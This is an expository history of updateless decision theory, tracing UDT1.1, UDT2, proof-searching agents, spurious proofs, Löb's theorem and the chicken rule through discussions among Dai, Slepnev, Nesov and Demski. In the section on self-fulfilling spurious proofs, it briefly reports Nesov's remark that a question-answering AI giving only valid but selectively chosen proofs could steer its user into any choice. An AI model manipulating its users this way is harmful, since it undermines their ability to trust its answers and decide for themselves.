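In a February 2018 post, *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev returned to these games and argued that if all the players have the same utility function, it is a Nash equilibrium for them all to use UDT, and this equilibrium gives everyone the highest possible expected utility. A player can therefore use UDT without assuming that the others run the same program. One reader suggested that this only justifies assuming that the others use UDT, and that UDT may not be the best reply if they have settled on something else. Slepnev accepted the rewording. The coin example illustrates the reader's point if two different people give the answers, because asking for $20 earns nothing if the other person always says $10.

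Another commenter took UDT1.1 to be a method of equilibrium selection. On this view, UDT1 may leave the agent in a poor equilibrium, and optimising the whole policy moves it to the best one. Slepnev disagreed and offered two games in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons:

- Both win $100 if both press button 1, and both win $200 if both press button 2. If they press different buttons, they win nothing.
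- The experimenter tells each of them which button to press, perhaps the same one and perhaps not. Both win $500 if both obey, both win $100 if only one obeys, and they win nothing if neither does.

The $100/$200 game has two equilibria, but Slepnev held that UDT1 can solve it. The players don't receive different instructions, so an agent can treat its decision as deciding for both. The $500 game has only one equilibrium, in which both players obey, and Slepnev held that UDT1 can't reach it. He concluded that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable but doesn't select among them.

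The commenter could not see why obeying was difficult for UDT1, unless the agent thought that its obedience made the other player less likely to obey. Even then, disobeying would be no better. If the other player obeys with probability q when this one obeys, obeying is worth 100 + 400q dollars, which is never less than $100. Disobeying is worth at most $100, because at most one of them then obeys.

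Slepnev explained that he was thinking of agents that use proofs instead of probabilities. His UDT1 agent looks for a proof that a particular action on its input leads to an exact utility. In the $500 game no such proof is easy to find, because the prize also depends on what the player with the other instruction does. A UDT1.1 agent can find one, because a whole map specifies both actions. The UDT1 agent's failure depends on requiring an exact figure. An agent that looked for guaranteed minimums could prove that obeying yields at least $100, and would obey. Slepnev acknowledged that the distinction might blur for agents with a mathematical intuition module, and that nobody could tell until someone had formalised the module.

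Each description fits some cases. In the coin example, a UDT1 agent can end up in either equilibrium, depending on its module, while UDT1.1 selects the better one. For the numbered copies, the two equilibria are f3 and f4, and a UDT1 agent whose module treats the copies alike can reach neither. UDT1.1 can reach either, but needs a tie-breaking rule to choose between them.

### McAllister's objection

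McAllister wasn't convinced that Dai's example required a new theory. In an exchange with Nesov and Dai on LessWrong, he pointed out that UDT1 places almost no restrictions on M, and he constructed a module with which a UDT1 agent solves the problem. Let AB stand for the history in which copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B, and likewise for the others. McAllister's module is certain of the following:

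| Input | Output considered | Predicted history | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | AB | 20 |
| 1 | B | BB | 0 |
| 2 | A | AA | 0 |
| 2 | B | AB | 20 |

The agent returns A on input 1 and B on input 2, and each copy gets $10. The module also correctly predicts that if someone tampered with copy 1 and made it return B, copy 2 would still return B, and the history would be BB.

Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had started from the answer and written a module to match it. The same method could make an agent take any action in any problem, including the worst action available. The module is supposed to be a general algorithm that works out consequences from the world programs, without anyone setting its values for each game.

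McAllister then tried to derive the module without assuming the answer. He proposed that the module should assign probability 1 to a single history for each output, that the agent should get the utility it expects from the output it returns, and that each prediction about an alternative should match what would happen if someone changed only that output of the program. He checked the possible modules for Dai's example case by case and found that only two satisfy all the conditions. One leads to AB and the other to BA, and an agent with either module wins.

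The result is correct, but it depends on both pure-strategy equilibria in Dai's example being best outcomes. McAllister's conditions require each instance to make its best choice given what the others actually do, so they amount to a definition of Nash equilibrium. In the coin example, a module could assign probability 1, on each input, to the counterpart saying $10. The agent then says $10 and gets $10, as it expected, and the module correctly predicts that switching one answer would yield nothing. This module meets every condition, yet the agent gets $10 less than it would with UDT1.1. McAllister doubted that his conditions would be enough in general.

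Nesov also asked which of the two surviving modules the agent would have. He argued that if nothing in the problem favours AB over BA, a module should be uncertain between them. McAllister thought that a fixed ordering could break the tie, as in UDT1.1. But each surviving module has one of the two winning policies built into its predictions, so choosing a module means choosing a policy. McAllister's example therefore shows that some UDT1 agents solve the problem, but not how to build one without first choosing a policy, which UDT1.1 leaves to the agent.

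### What UDT1.1 leaves undefined

M is still a placeholder, and M(f, E) involves a larger logical counterfactual than M(X, Y, E) because it supposes an output for every input at once. The new formula also does not resolve Drescher's objection about predictors.

Nesov at first doubted that a single map from the set I could represent a strategy that interacts with its environment over many steps. Dai reminded him that the input includes the agent's memories, so one map can cover the whole interaction. Demski later kept this convention in *Understanding Trust*, which defines policies as maps from observations to actions and counts memory as part of the observation.

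But an agent that can't bound its future memories can't bound the length of its inputs either, so the set I may be infinite. McAllister noted that an agent could not compute EU(f) for infinitely many maps one at a time, and that there might be no best map among them. Nesov answered that the formula defines what makes a decision optimal, not how to find one, and that an agent with more resources can find better approximations. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it leaves open which approximation a real agent should use. Even a finite set quickly becomes too large to search, and later work on finite trees examines in which environments the UDT1 calculation, which takes less computation, is enough.

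The copies need to break ties the same way, whereas in most decision problems an agent can choose any of the equally good options. If the numbered copies have different source code, copy 1 might break a tie in favor of f3 and copy 2 in favor of f4. Copy 1 then returns f3(1) = A, copy 2 returns f4(2) = A, and they get nothing. One commenter asked what would happen if Omega labelled the agents with a spade and a club instead of numbers. Alphabetical order puts clubs first, but bridge players rank spades higher, and an agent can't be sure that a differently written program uses the same order. Dai presented his fix as straightforward only for agents that share both source code and preferences. His later UDT2 handles the numbered copies without a built-in instruction to ignore the input, provided that the agent's module predicts that both copies will rewrite themselves into the same program.

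The problem is harder when agents have different preferences. Dai described two agents that are identical except in what they want. Each chooses C or D. If they choose the same letter, both get 0, and if they choose differently, the one that chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4. Both want their choices to differ, but each would rather be the one that gets 5, so they have no common ranking of joint policies, and Dai knew of no principled way for them to choose. He had once hoped that agents pursuing their own preferences would reach fair outcomes by taking logical correlations into account. He now suspected this was wrong, because correlations were not always enough even for copies with the same goal, and he suggested specifying directly how agents should merge their preferences.

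Demski's 2019 post attributes the difficulty to the prior. Instances of one agent start from the same prior, so they can coordinate by choosing a policy as if none of them had observed anything yet. Separately built agents have no reason to share a prior, and by declining to update, each also gives up evidence about the other. Each also wants to commit before the other does, which pushes both to decide early, when they know least. Slepnev limits his claim to games in which the players want the same thing, or in which some group of them can enforce the outcome that all its members like best. He leaves the prisoner's dilemma to a theory of bargaining.

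## 2010 to 2011: UDT2 chooses which program to become, and when

UDT1.1 compares maps from inputs to outputs. If two programs implement the same map, UDT1.1's formula gives them the same value, even if one answers at once and the other computes for a year first. Between 2009 and 2011, Dai, Drescher, Slepnev and others discussed problems in which this difference determines what the agent gets. Some of these discussions took place on a private mailing list called the decision theory workshop, where Dai sketched UDT2 in January 2011 as a possible solution.

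### Agent simulates predictor

Drescher proposed the best known of these problems, "agent simulates predictor", in April 2010. Slepnev published it with his permission in *Example decision theory problem* (May 2011). It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor doesn't simulate the agent in detail. It knows which decision theory the agent uses and how much it can compute, and it reasons from that. The agent uses UDT and can simulate the predictor completely. Drescher's argument runs as follows:

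1. While working out the consequences of its options, the agent simulates the predictor and learns what the prediction is.
2. The prediction now has probability 1 whichever output the agent considers, so the agent no longer treats it as depending on its choice.
3. With the prediction fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything. It leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

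Let p be the probability that the predictor expects one box if the agent takes one, and let q be the probability that it expects one box if the agent takes both. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so one box is better when p − q is greater than 0.001. An agent that knows only that the predictor is usually right might have p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, and would take one box. Once the agent has finished the simulation, p and q are equal, and it takes both.

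UDT was supposed to prevent agents from doing worse in this way because of what they know. A UDT agent doesn't condition on its input, but it still learns mathematical facts by computing, and in this problem the prediction is one of those facts. UDT1 keeps the weights of the world programs fixed, but its intuition module can become certain of anything it can work out.

Slepnev's post also gives a version with proofs in place of probabilities. The agent generates every proof up to some length M and takes the action for which it has proved the greatest utility. The predictor generates proofs up to a much smaller length N, but it has an extra axiom that the agent's formal system is consistent. The predictor can reason that the agent has time to simulate it, and so will prove that the closed box contains X dollars, for some X. The agent will then prove that taking one box yields X and taking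 both yields X + 1,000. If it took one box anyway, it must have found another proof that one box yields more than X + 1,000. Its system would then have proved two different amounts for the action it actually took, which a consistent system can't do. The predictor concludes that the agent will take both boxes.

One commenter thought that the extra axiom gave the predictor an unfair advantage. The agent can't have a matching axiom about the predictor, because if each had an axiom asserting that the other is consistent, both would be inconsistent. Without the axiom, the predictor couldn't prove what the agent will do. The complaint is reasonable for the proof version, but Drescher's informal problem needs only a predictor that understands how UDT agents behave.

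*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a 2015 post, examines the roles of axioms and computing power. One party searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, but it searches only proofs up to a fixed length.

If the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic, the agent can prove that it takes one box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does. The predictor fills the box when it finds such a proof, so the agent can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff and takes one box, as predicted.

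If the agent and the predictor swap systems, the agent takes both boxes. If the closed box were full, the agent would prove that taking both yields $1,001,000 and would take both. If it were empty, the agent would prove that taking both yields $1,000, find nothing better, and still take both. The predictor can prove all this, so it leaves the box empty. A commenter observed that the agent's system here doesn't know that the predictor's system is consistent, so taking both boxes may be right, but still found it worrying that the agent can prove "if I take one box, I get nothing" and not "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000".

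Another reader of Slepnev's post rejected the problem as ill-posed. In this reader's framework, a world takes a strategy and returns an outcome, so a predictor inside it may examine the agent's strategy but not the decision theory that produced it. Nesov had made a similar request on the mailing list in April 2010, asking for the environment as a function of the agent's strategy. Dai replied that this didn't seem possible in general and gave two examples.

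### Two Newcomb variants with step limits

In the first example, which Dai describes in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Omega has run an exact simulation of you for 10^100 ticks, or computation steps. It predicted "one box" if the simulation returned "one box" within that time, and otherwise it predicted "two boxes". You now have 10^200 ticks in which to make the real decision, and they cost you nothing. With the usual amounts in the boxes, the results are:

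| | Answer within 10^100 ticks | Answer later |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Both "one box" entries belong to the same input-output map, so UDT1.1 has to give that map a single value, even though the agent gets a million dollars or nothing depending on when it answers. A UDT1 agent that uses the time available will answer late.

The other example rewards the opposite behaviour. Omega shows you a million boxes and lets you choose one. It has spent 10^100 ticks predicting your choice, using whatever computational shortcuts it could find, and has put $1 million in every box except the one it expects you to take. You have 10^100 + 10^50 ticks, and you don't have the source code of Omega's predictor.

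No box is inherently better than another. If Omega could only guess at random, an agent would get $999,999 on average from any box. An agent that sees a million equally good options and takes the first is easy to predict and gets nothing. To win, it needs to reach its choice through a calculation that Omega can't finish or shorten. The agent has only slightly more time than Omega, in proportion, so even a slight shortcut could let Omega predict its choice.

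Dai concluded that in both cases the predictability of the computation matters at least as much as the decision it leads to, and that other properties of the computation might matter too. He wasn't sure that UDT1 fails here for the same reason as in Drescher's problem. Thinking for too long hurts the agent in both Drescher's problem and the timed simulation, but he allowed that the similarity might be superficial.

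### The unintentional simulation problem

Drescher said that he had distilled his problem from earlier prisoner's dilemmas by Dai and others that have the same difficulty. Dai had raised one in August 2009 in the comments on Yudkowsky's summary of TDT. In Dai's condensed version from 2011, two UDT1 or UDT1.1 agents play a single round. Both know that agent A must decide within 10^100 ticks and that agent B has 3^^^3 ticks. The second number is an exponential tower of 3s more than seven trillion levels high.

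B uses its time to look for the logical consequences of cooperating and defecting, and is likely to simulate A and so prove what A does. Once B knows A's move, its own choice makes no difference to that move, so defecting is better. With the payoffs used earlier for two AIs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects), B gains 2 by defecting if A cooperates and 1 if A defects.

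A can foresee this without simulating B, because it only has to know that a UDT1 agent with so much time will probably find out A's move and then defect. A therefore defects as well, and each gets 1. B loses the chance of mutual cooperation because of its extra computing time.

The simulation is unintentional because B never decides to run it. When Dai first described the problem, Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent shouldn't regret having more computing power, since it can always use less. But a UDT1 agent can't choose to use less, because its intuition module determines what to compute and the formula optimises only the output. Always computing less isn't a general solution either, because in rock-paper-scissors a player who can work out the opponent's move wins every time.

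### Programs and times as options

Dai proposed solving this with two changes to UDT1. The agent should choose among the programs it could rewrite itself into, and it should consider the consequences of the time it spends choosing. He thought both changes were necessary anyway, because an agent can't improve itself without comparing programs or economise on computation without counting the time it uses.

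UDT2 therefore optimises over a program T and a time t together. Dai's sketch assumes an intuition module that runs continuously and keeps refining its beliefs about mathematics. The agent S, having received input X, proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It lets the module run for a while and then interrupts it.
2. For every program T, it asks the module about the logical consequences of the statement "S, upon input X, becomes T at time t", where t is the time at which the current interruption ends.
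3. It finds the T with the highest expected utility according to the module's present beliefs.
4. It returns T(X), the output of that program on the input.

One of the programs the agent can choose is equivalent to running the module for another period and then querying it again. The agent can therefore keep thinking, but only when that looks better than every way of stopping.

Dai gave no formula. Adapting the one that McAllister wrote for UDT1, the expected utility of becoming T at time t might be

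EU_X(T, t) = Σ M_t(X, T, E) × U(E)

M_t(X, T, E) is the probability the module assigns at time t to the execution histories E if S, on input X, becomes T at that time. Unlike in UDT1 and UDT1.1, where M is a fixed function, M changes here as the module works, so the agent's choice depends on when it consults the module.

Dai believed that UDT2 solves Drescher's problem and both of his own Newcomb variants, but he skipped the details. For Drescher's problem, the reasoning is presumably as follows. At an early interruption, the module hasn't yet simulated the predictor and may still have p = 0.99 and q = 0.01. Becoming a program that takes one box is then worth $990,000, and becoming one that takes both is worth $11,000. If the module can tell that more thinking will end with the agent taking both boxes, as the predictor expects, then continuing is worth only about $1,000. So the agent stops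 thinking and takes one box.

In the timed simulation, the statement the module evaluates includes t, so the module can distinguish becoming a one-boxing program before tick 10^100 from becoming one afterwards. With the million boxes, the agent could become a program that runs a very long calculation with no known shortcut and uses the result to pick the box.

### The program K

Dai's starting point was an idea about what A should do in the prisoner's dilemma with B. Instead of choosing a move, A should turn itself into a program K, which does the following:

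```
K:
    simulate the original agents A and B
    if both of them turn into K within the time limit:
        return "C"
    otherwise:
        return "D"
```

K can refer to itself because a program can contain a description of its own code. If A and B both become K in time, the condition holds, so both copies of K cooperate and each agent gets 3. If A becomes K and B doesn't, K defects and B gets at most 1. B therefore does best to become K.

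This reasoning holds even if B simulates A first. Under UDT1, B learned whether A would return "C" or "D" and could then do nothing to affect that move. Under UDT2, B may learn that A becomes K, but K's move still depends on whether B becomes K too. Dai argued that B could easily prove that A will defect if B doesn't become K in time, so B's best choice would be to become K at some suitable t.

Becoming K is also fairly safe for A. K cooperates only if both agents have become K, and then the other copy cooperates too, so A can't get 0. If B became an unconditional cooperator instead, K would defect and A would get 5.

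K's time limit must let it finish within A's 10^100 ticks, some of which K spends simulating B. B must therefore commit while A still has time to check, although B could go on thinking for far longer. The agents also have to choose the same K. If their versions had different time limits, each would find that the other agent had become a different program, and both would defect. B could avoid this by simulating A until A commits and then copying A's choice, provided the limit leaves enough time.

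It is harder to explain why A should offer terms as fair as K's. If the programs can randomise, A could become a program that cooperates with probability 0.6 when B has become an unconditional cooperator, and defects otherwise. If B accepts, it gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, and A gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. If B refuses, it gets at most 1. B would therefore have the same reason to accept this offer as to become K, unless it had already committed to refusing such offers. Dai claimed only that UDT2 was perhaps a better starting point than UDT1.1 for thinking about bargaining.

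### The numbered copies under UDT2

UDT1.1 makes the two numbered copies choose different letters by having each of them ignore its number until it has picked a map. Dai hoped that UDT2 would get the same result without such a rule. Each copy would know its number from the start and would turn itself into

T = "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B"

Copy 1 then returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets $10. Either copy will see becoming T as a good choice only if its module treats one copy's choice to become T as evidence that the other will too. Dai thought this assumption was reasonable.

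The assumption matters because copy 1 could also become the program "always return A", which gives the same output as T on input 1. T is better only because of what the module infers about copy 2. If copy 1 becomes T, copy 2 probably becomes T and returns B, whereas if copy 1 becomes "always return A", copy 2 probably does the same and both get nothing. The module must therefore connect the copies' choices of program, not just the letters they return. Under UDT1, a correlation between letters made both options look worthless.

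There is still a tie, because the program that returns B on input 1 and A on input 2 is as good as T. The copies run the same code, so they can break the tie the same way, as under UDT1.1. But if their numbers affected how they broke it, they could still choose the same letter.

### What the sketch leaves out

Dai wrote in 2011 that it was "not entirely clear yet" how to formulate UDT2 more precisely. One difficulty is that there are infinitely many programs T, so the agent can't ask about all of them during an interruption. Asking about more of them also takes longer, which makes t later and changes the consequences the module has to estimate. The sketch also doesn't specify when the interruptions should come. If the first interruption came after tick 10^100, the agent would lose the timed simulation before considering any option.

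A definition would also need a theory of what the module believes at each moment. The solution to Drescher's problem requires a module that has already worked out how the predictor responds to different kinds of agent, but not the prediction itself. If the module has worked out less than this, the agent may commit to a bad program, and if it has also worked out the prediction, the agent's choice is no longer correlated with that prediction.

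A related problem is that the value of thinking further depends on what the module will conclude later and what the agent will then do. If, in Drescher's problem, the module wrongly predicts that the agent will still take one box after more thought, thinking further looks no worse than stopping, and the agent may continue until it has simulated the predictor.

Dai proved nothing about UDT2. He found it "plausible" that A would become K, but he didn't derive this from assumptions about the module, and it is hard to see how he could have without a definition of M_t.

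### Later views of UDT2

Slepnev told his readers in May 2011 that Dai had a tentative theory that solved Drescher's problem, but didn't explain it. When Dai reposted the sketch publicly in 2019, he said he was doing so because he occasionally wanted to refer to it, though he was "not very happy with it currently".

In another LessWrong discussion, Dai said he thought UDT2 did better than UDT1.1 on agent simulates predictor, although it was less elegant than he had hoped. He also objected to a proposal to define a class of "fair" problems that excludes agent simulates predictor. He argued that if one theory does well on fair problems and another does well on the rest, an agent could identify which kind it faces and apply the right theory, and that this combination would itself be a decision theory that does well on both. The argument is a reason to keep looking for such a theory, but identifying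 the problem also takes computation. The agent would have to recognise its situation before it had worked out the prediction, so it would still have to decide when to stop thinking.

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017) handles the agent-simulates-predictor problem by letting an early stage of the agent's mathematical reasoning choose the policy. In a comment there, Demski wrote that he didn't expect this method to solve any problem that UDT2 would get wrong. He described the method as mostly updateless, in contrast to a totally updateless theory, so by "UDT2" he may have meant an ideal rather than the details of Dai's sketch. By 2019, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he had come to suspect that UDT was wrong in spirit as well as in detail, and he connected this with its difficulties with logical uncertainty.

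Dai returned to the subject in 2023 with *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. His list of problems includes how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals, and whether an agent using those definitions would make reasonable decisions. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any problem on the list.

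## 2010 to 2014: agents that search for proofs about their own actions

UDT1, UDT1.1 and UDT2 all depend on a mathematical intuition module that nobody had specified. In August 2010, Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* replaced the module with a proof search that can be programmed. The agent uses no probabilities. It has its own source code and the world's, and it searches for proofs of what each action would lead to.

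### Slepnev's first agent

In Slepnev's set-up, a program called agent() returns a number that stands for an action. Another program, world(), calls agent() and returns a utility. Newcomb's problem looks like this, with 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both:

```
world():
    box1 = 1,000
    if agent() = 2: box2 = 0
    otherwise:      box2 = 1,000,000
    if agent() = 2: return box1 + box2
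    otherwise:      return box2
```

The agent has two steps:

1. Check every proof up to a fixed length, and note each theorem of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U".
2. Return the A from the theorem with the largest U.

Two of these theorems are easy to prove from the code of world() alone. If the agent returns 1, world() returns 1,000,000, and if the agent returns 2, world() returns 1,000. The agent therefore returns 1. It never runs world(), so it doesn't get stuck in a loop in which each program waits for the other.

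The agent returns 1, so "agent() = 2" is false. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000" by tracing the agent's full run. An agent that found this proof would take both boxes, expecting a billion dollars.

Slepnev's agent can't find this proof if its formal system is sound. If it did, it would return 2, which would make the premise true, and the world would yield 1,000. The system would then have proved a falsehood. The proof does exist, but it has to trace a run that checks every proof up to the limit, so it is longer than the limit.

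The largest payoff the agent finds is always correct, because the agent makes the premise true by taking the corresponding action. In Newcomb's problem, that payoff is at least 1,000,000, since the search covers the easy theorem about returning 1. Only returning 1 yields that much, so the agent takes one box.

One reader asked why the agent couldn't follow this argument itself, conclude that it won't return 2, and then derive any statement from "agent() = 2". The argument assumes that the formal system is at least consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system containing Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the agent can't complete the argument.

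Other readers asked what the proofs add, since an agent could instead replace each call to agent() in the world program with 1, then with 2, and compare the results. Slepnev conceded that the proofs add little in simple cases. They matter when the world contains another program, agent2(), with different code that provably returns the same output. Substitution leaves agent2() unchanged, so in a prisoner's dilemma the agent might defect against what is effectively a copy of itself. By searching for proofs, the agent can find that the two outputs always match. This partly answers Drescher's objection to UDT1, because the agent itself works out which parts of the world vary with its choice, at least where it can prove the connection.

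The agent's predictions about the actions it rejects are not guaranteed to be true. If it finds that returning 1 implies 5 and returning 2 implies 1,000, it will return 2 and get 1,000, but it may be wrong that returning 1 would have yielded 5. These errors are harmless if the search is long enough to reach the real theorem about the best action. But the length limit is an arbitrary number in the agent's code, and Slepnev had no way to derive a sufficient limit from the world program. An obvious alternative is to stop searching once the agent has found one theorem for each action.

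### Spurious proofs in the $5 and $10 problem

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and the world pays whatever it takes. The agent stops searching once it has a theorem about each option. The first two it finds are these:

- If the agent takes $5, the world yields 5.
- If the agent takes $10, the world yields 0.

The agent takes $5. Because it doesn't take $10, the second statement has a false premise and is therefore true. The formal system has proved nothing false, but the agent gets $5 less than it could have. The agent takes $5 because it finds a proof of the second statement, and that proof exists because the agent takes $5. This is a spurious proof.

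A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains how such a circle can start. Let S be a formal system that contains Peano arithmetic, and let P be any statement. Löb's theorem says that if S proves

"if S proves P, then P"

then S proves P. One might expect a sound system to prove this conditional for every P, since everything it proves is true. According to the theorem, it can do so only for statements that it already proves.

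Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose S proves the conditional "if S proves P, then P" but doesn't prove P. Then S remains consistent if we add "not P" as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that S doesn't prove P, because otherwise P would follow from the conditional. But S fails to prove P exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.

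Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, applies this to the $5 and $10 problem. Suppose the agent first checks for a proof that taking $5 yields 5 and for a proof that taking $10 yields 0, and that Peano arithmetic can establish this from the agent's code. Peano arithmetic can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes $5.
2. Then there is also a proof that it doesn't take $10.
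3. From this follows a proof that taking $10 yields 0, because the premise is false.
4. The agent finds that proof before any other about $10, and it also finds that taking $5 yields 5.
5. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes $5.

Peano arithmetic has now proved that if there is a proof that the agent takes $5, then the agent takes $5. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. Since Peano arithmetic is sound, the agent does take $5.

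The argument relies on what Peano arithmetic can prove about the order of the search. The existence of a proof doesn't imply that the agent will find it before a conflicting one. With a different order, similar reasoning can prove that the agent takes $10.

### An agent that checks the proofs it receives

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs threaten UDT, and Nesov and another participant asked for a formal example. Slepnev gave one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (March 2012). In the example, the world yields 5 if the agent A takes action 1, and 10 if it does anything else. A separate program, Q, gives A a proof, which A checks. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is the best one, A takes that action. Otherwise A solves the problem on its own.

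Slepnev makes Q search for a proof of one particular statement, X:

"If A takes action 1, the world yields 5, and if A doesn't take action 1, the world yields at most 5."

Suppose X has a proof. Q searches all possible proofs, so it finds one. A confirms the proof is valid and takes action 1, and the world yields 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So if X has a proof, X is true. Peano arithmetic can formalize this reasoning from the code of the three programs, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, A accepts it, and A gets 5 when it could have had 10.

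Slepnev had to use a program that generates the proof instead of a fixed text P. The text would have to contain statements about what A does on receiving P, so it would have to be longer than itself.

In a comment on *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Nesov pointed out that Q is dangerous because it is selective about proofs. An ordinary search accepts any proof of the right form, whereas Q rejects the natural ones until it finds a particular proof. Because A acts on whatever valid proof it receives, this selectiveness is enough to make X true. Nesov joked that this took the danger of question-answering AI systems to a new level, since a system that gives only valid arguments could still talk its user into anything.

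The same thing could happen by accident. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it returns 10. A natural proof that the other action is better has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof for action 1 doesn't, so it stays short. A designer might reasonably have the module start with actions likely to have short proofs, and the agent would then get 5. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent would take the right action for a spurious reason.

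It was harder to settle whether a world can mislead an agent that simply checks all proofs in order of length. One commenter proposed a series of worlds meant to do this, and Slepnev found gaps in the arguments for several of them. The commenter withdrew another after noticing that its trap worked against every agent. No agent could have received 10 in that world, so taking 5 there is not a mistake.

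### A provability oracle and the chicken rule

Slepnev and Nesov had already found a way to exclude spurious proofs in an idealised setting. Slepnev described it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (December 2011). A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any program will ever stop. To find out whether a formal system S proves a statement, the agent uses the oracle to check whether a program that searches every possible proof, and stops if it finds a proof of the statement, will ever stop. If it won't, S has no proof of the statement of any length, so the agent doesn't need to limit the length of the proofs it considers.

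A reader objected that a halting oracle can't answer every question about programs that use the oracle, as this agent does. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only about proof searches, which are ordinary programs. These searches look for proofs of statements that mention the agent, but S only needs to assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

Let A be the agent and U the world program. A does the following:

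1. If S proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "A() = a implies U() = u". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe because the agent threatens to do whatever S proves it won't do. If S proved "A() ≠ a", A would return an action that S had ruled out, and S would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore never proves such a statement, and A never has to carry out its threat.

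For Newcomb's problem, U is the same program as before, with A() in place of agent(). Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that A takes one box.

**Lemma 1.** S proves that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000, and that A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000.

*Proof.* If A() = 1, U puts 1,000,000 in the closed box and returns that amount. If A() = 2, U leaves the closed box empty and returns 1,000. S can prove both from the code of U alone.

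**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.

*Proof.* Suppose S also proved that A() = 1 implies U() = 42. By Lemma 1, A() = 1 would then imply that U() is both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make A return 1, so S would have proved something false and would be unsound. The same argument applies to any other false payoff for either action.

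A therefore gets past step 1, finds 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, and takes one box.

Slepnev first wrote that a false payoff would make S inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. The distinction matters because A can return 1 even when S can't prove that it does. To prove it, S might first have to prove that it has no proof of A() ≠ 2. An inconsistent system proves everything, so S would then also be proving its own consistency, which it can't do.

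For similar reasons, S can't prove Lemma 2 or predict what A will do. If S proved A() = 1, it would also prove A() ≠ 2, and step 1 would apply. Proving that A takes one box requires a stronger system than S, such as ZFC if S is Peano arithmetic. A's action is still predetermined, but in Slepnev's words, "determinism is just out of the formal system's reach".

The model defines an action as optimal relative to S if S proves a payoff for every available action and this action's payoff is the highest. The chicken rule ensures that a sound S proves at most one payoff for each action, since two different payoffs would imply that A doesn't take that action. Without the rule, S could prove many payoffs for one action, and the definition might not identify a best action. A always returns an action that is optimal relative to S, if there is one. The 2010 agent had no comparable standard, because its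 choice could depend on an arbitrary limit.

The result carries over to a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, played by two copies of A. S can prove from the code that both copies return the same action. It therefore proves that cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1, so both copies cooperate.

Nesov had stated the chicken rule months earlier, in about April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Readers looked for alternatives to this strange instruction. One suggested that A should ignore any action that S proves A won't take. Nesov objected that S's proofs would then determine the decision. If S proved that A takes $5, A would ignore the $10 and take the $5 without comparing the two.

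Another idea was to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that it could never be certain that it wouldn't take a given action. Slepnev replied that this depends on how the agent's copies are correlated. If the agent's two runs in Newcomb's problem use the same random number, the agent is given the location of its copies as part of the problem. If they use separate random numbers, a random change in the choice doesn't change the prediction, and the agent still has to work out by logic how the two are connected.

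### Lower bounds, formulas and a search without an oracle

Step 3 of the oracle model assumes that the agent can always tell which of two payoffs is higher. This is easy with fractions but can fail with real numbers, as *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (January 2012) points out ("cousin_it" is Slepnev's username). The post proposes an agent without an oracle that spends a limited time searching for proofs that an action yields at least some amount, then takes the action with the highest proved minimum. As with the 2010 agent, that minimum has to be correct because the agent takes the corresponding action. With enough time, the agent finds minimums close enough to the true payoffs to choose well. This version avoids the oracle and the chicken rule but brings back an arbitrary limit on the search.

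Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, wrote out full proofs for a version in which the agent is a formula of Peano arithmetic, not a program. It chooses between C and D by these rules, in order:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent chooses C, choose D.
2. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent chooses D, choose C.
3. If, for some numbers a > b, Peano arithmetic proves that C yields a and D yields b, choose C.
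4. Otherwise, choose D.

The formula has to mention itself, and a standard result called the diagonal lemma makes this possible. Nisan showed that the agent never uses the first two rules, provided that Peano arithmetic stays consistent when one adds the axiom that it is consistent, which is a weaker assumption than soundness. The agent cooperates with another instance of itself in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1. The agent has no rule about copies, so its cooperation follows entirely from what Peano arithmetic can prove.

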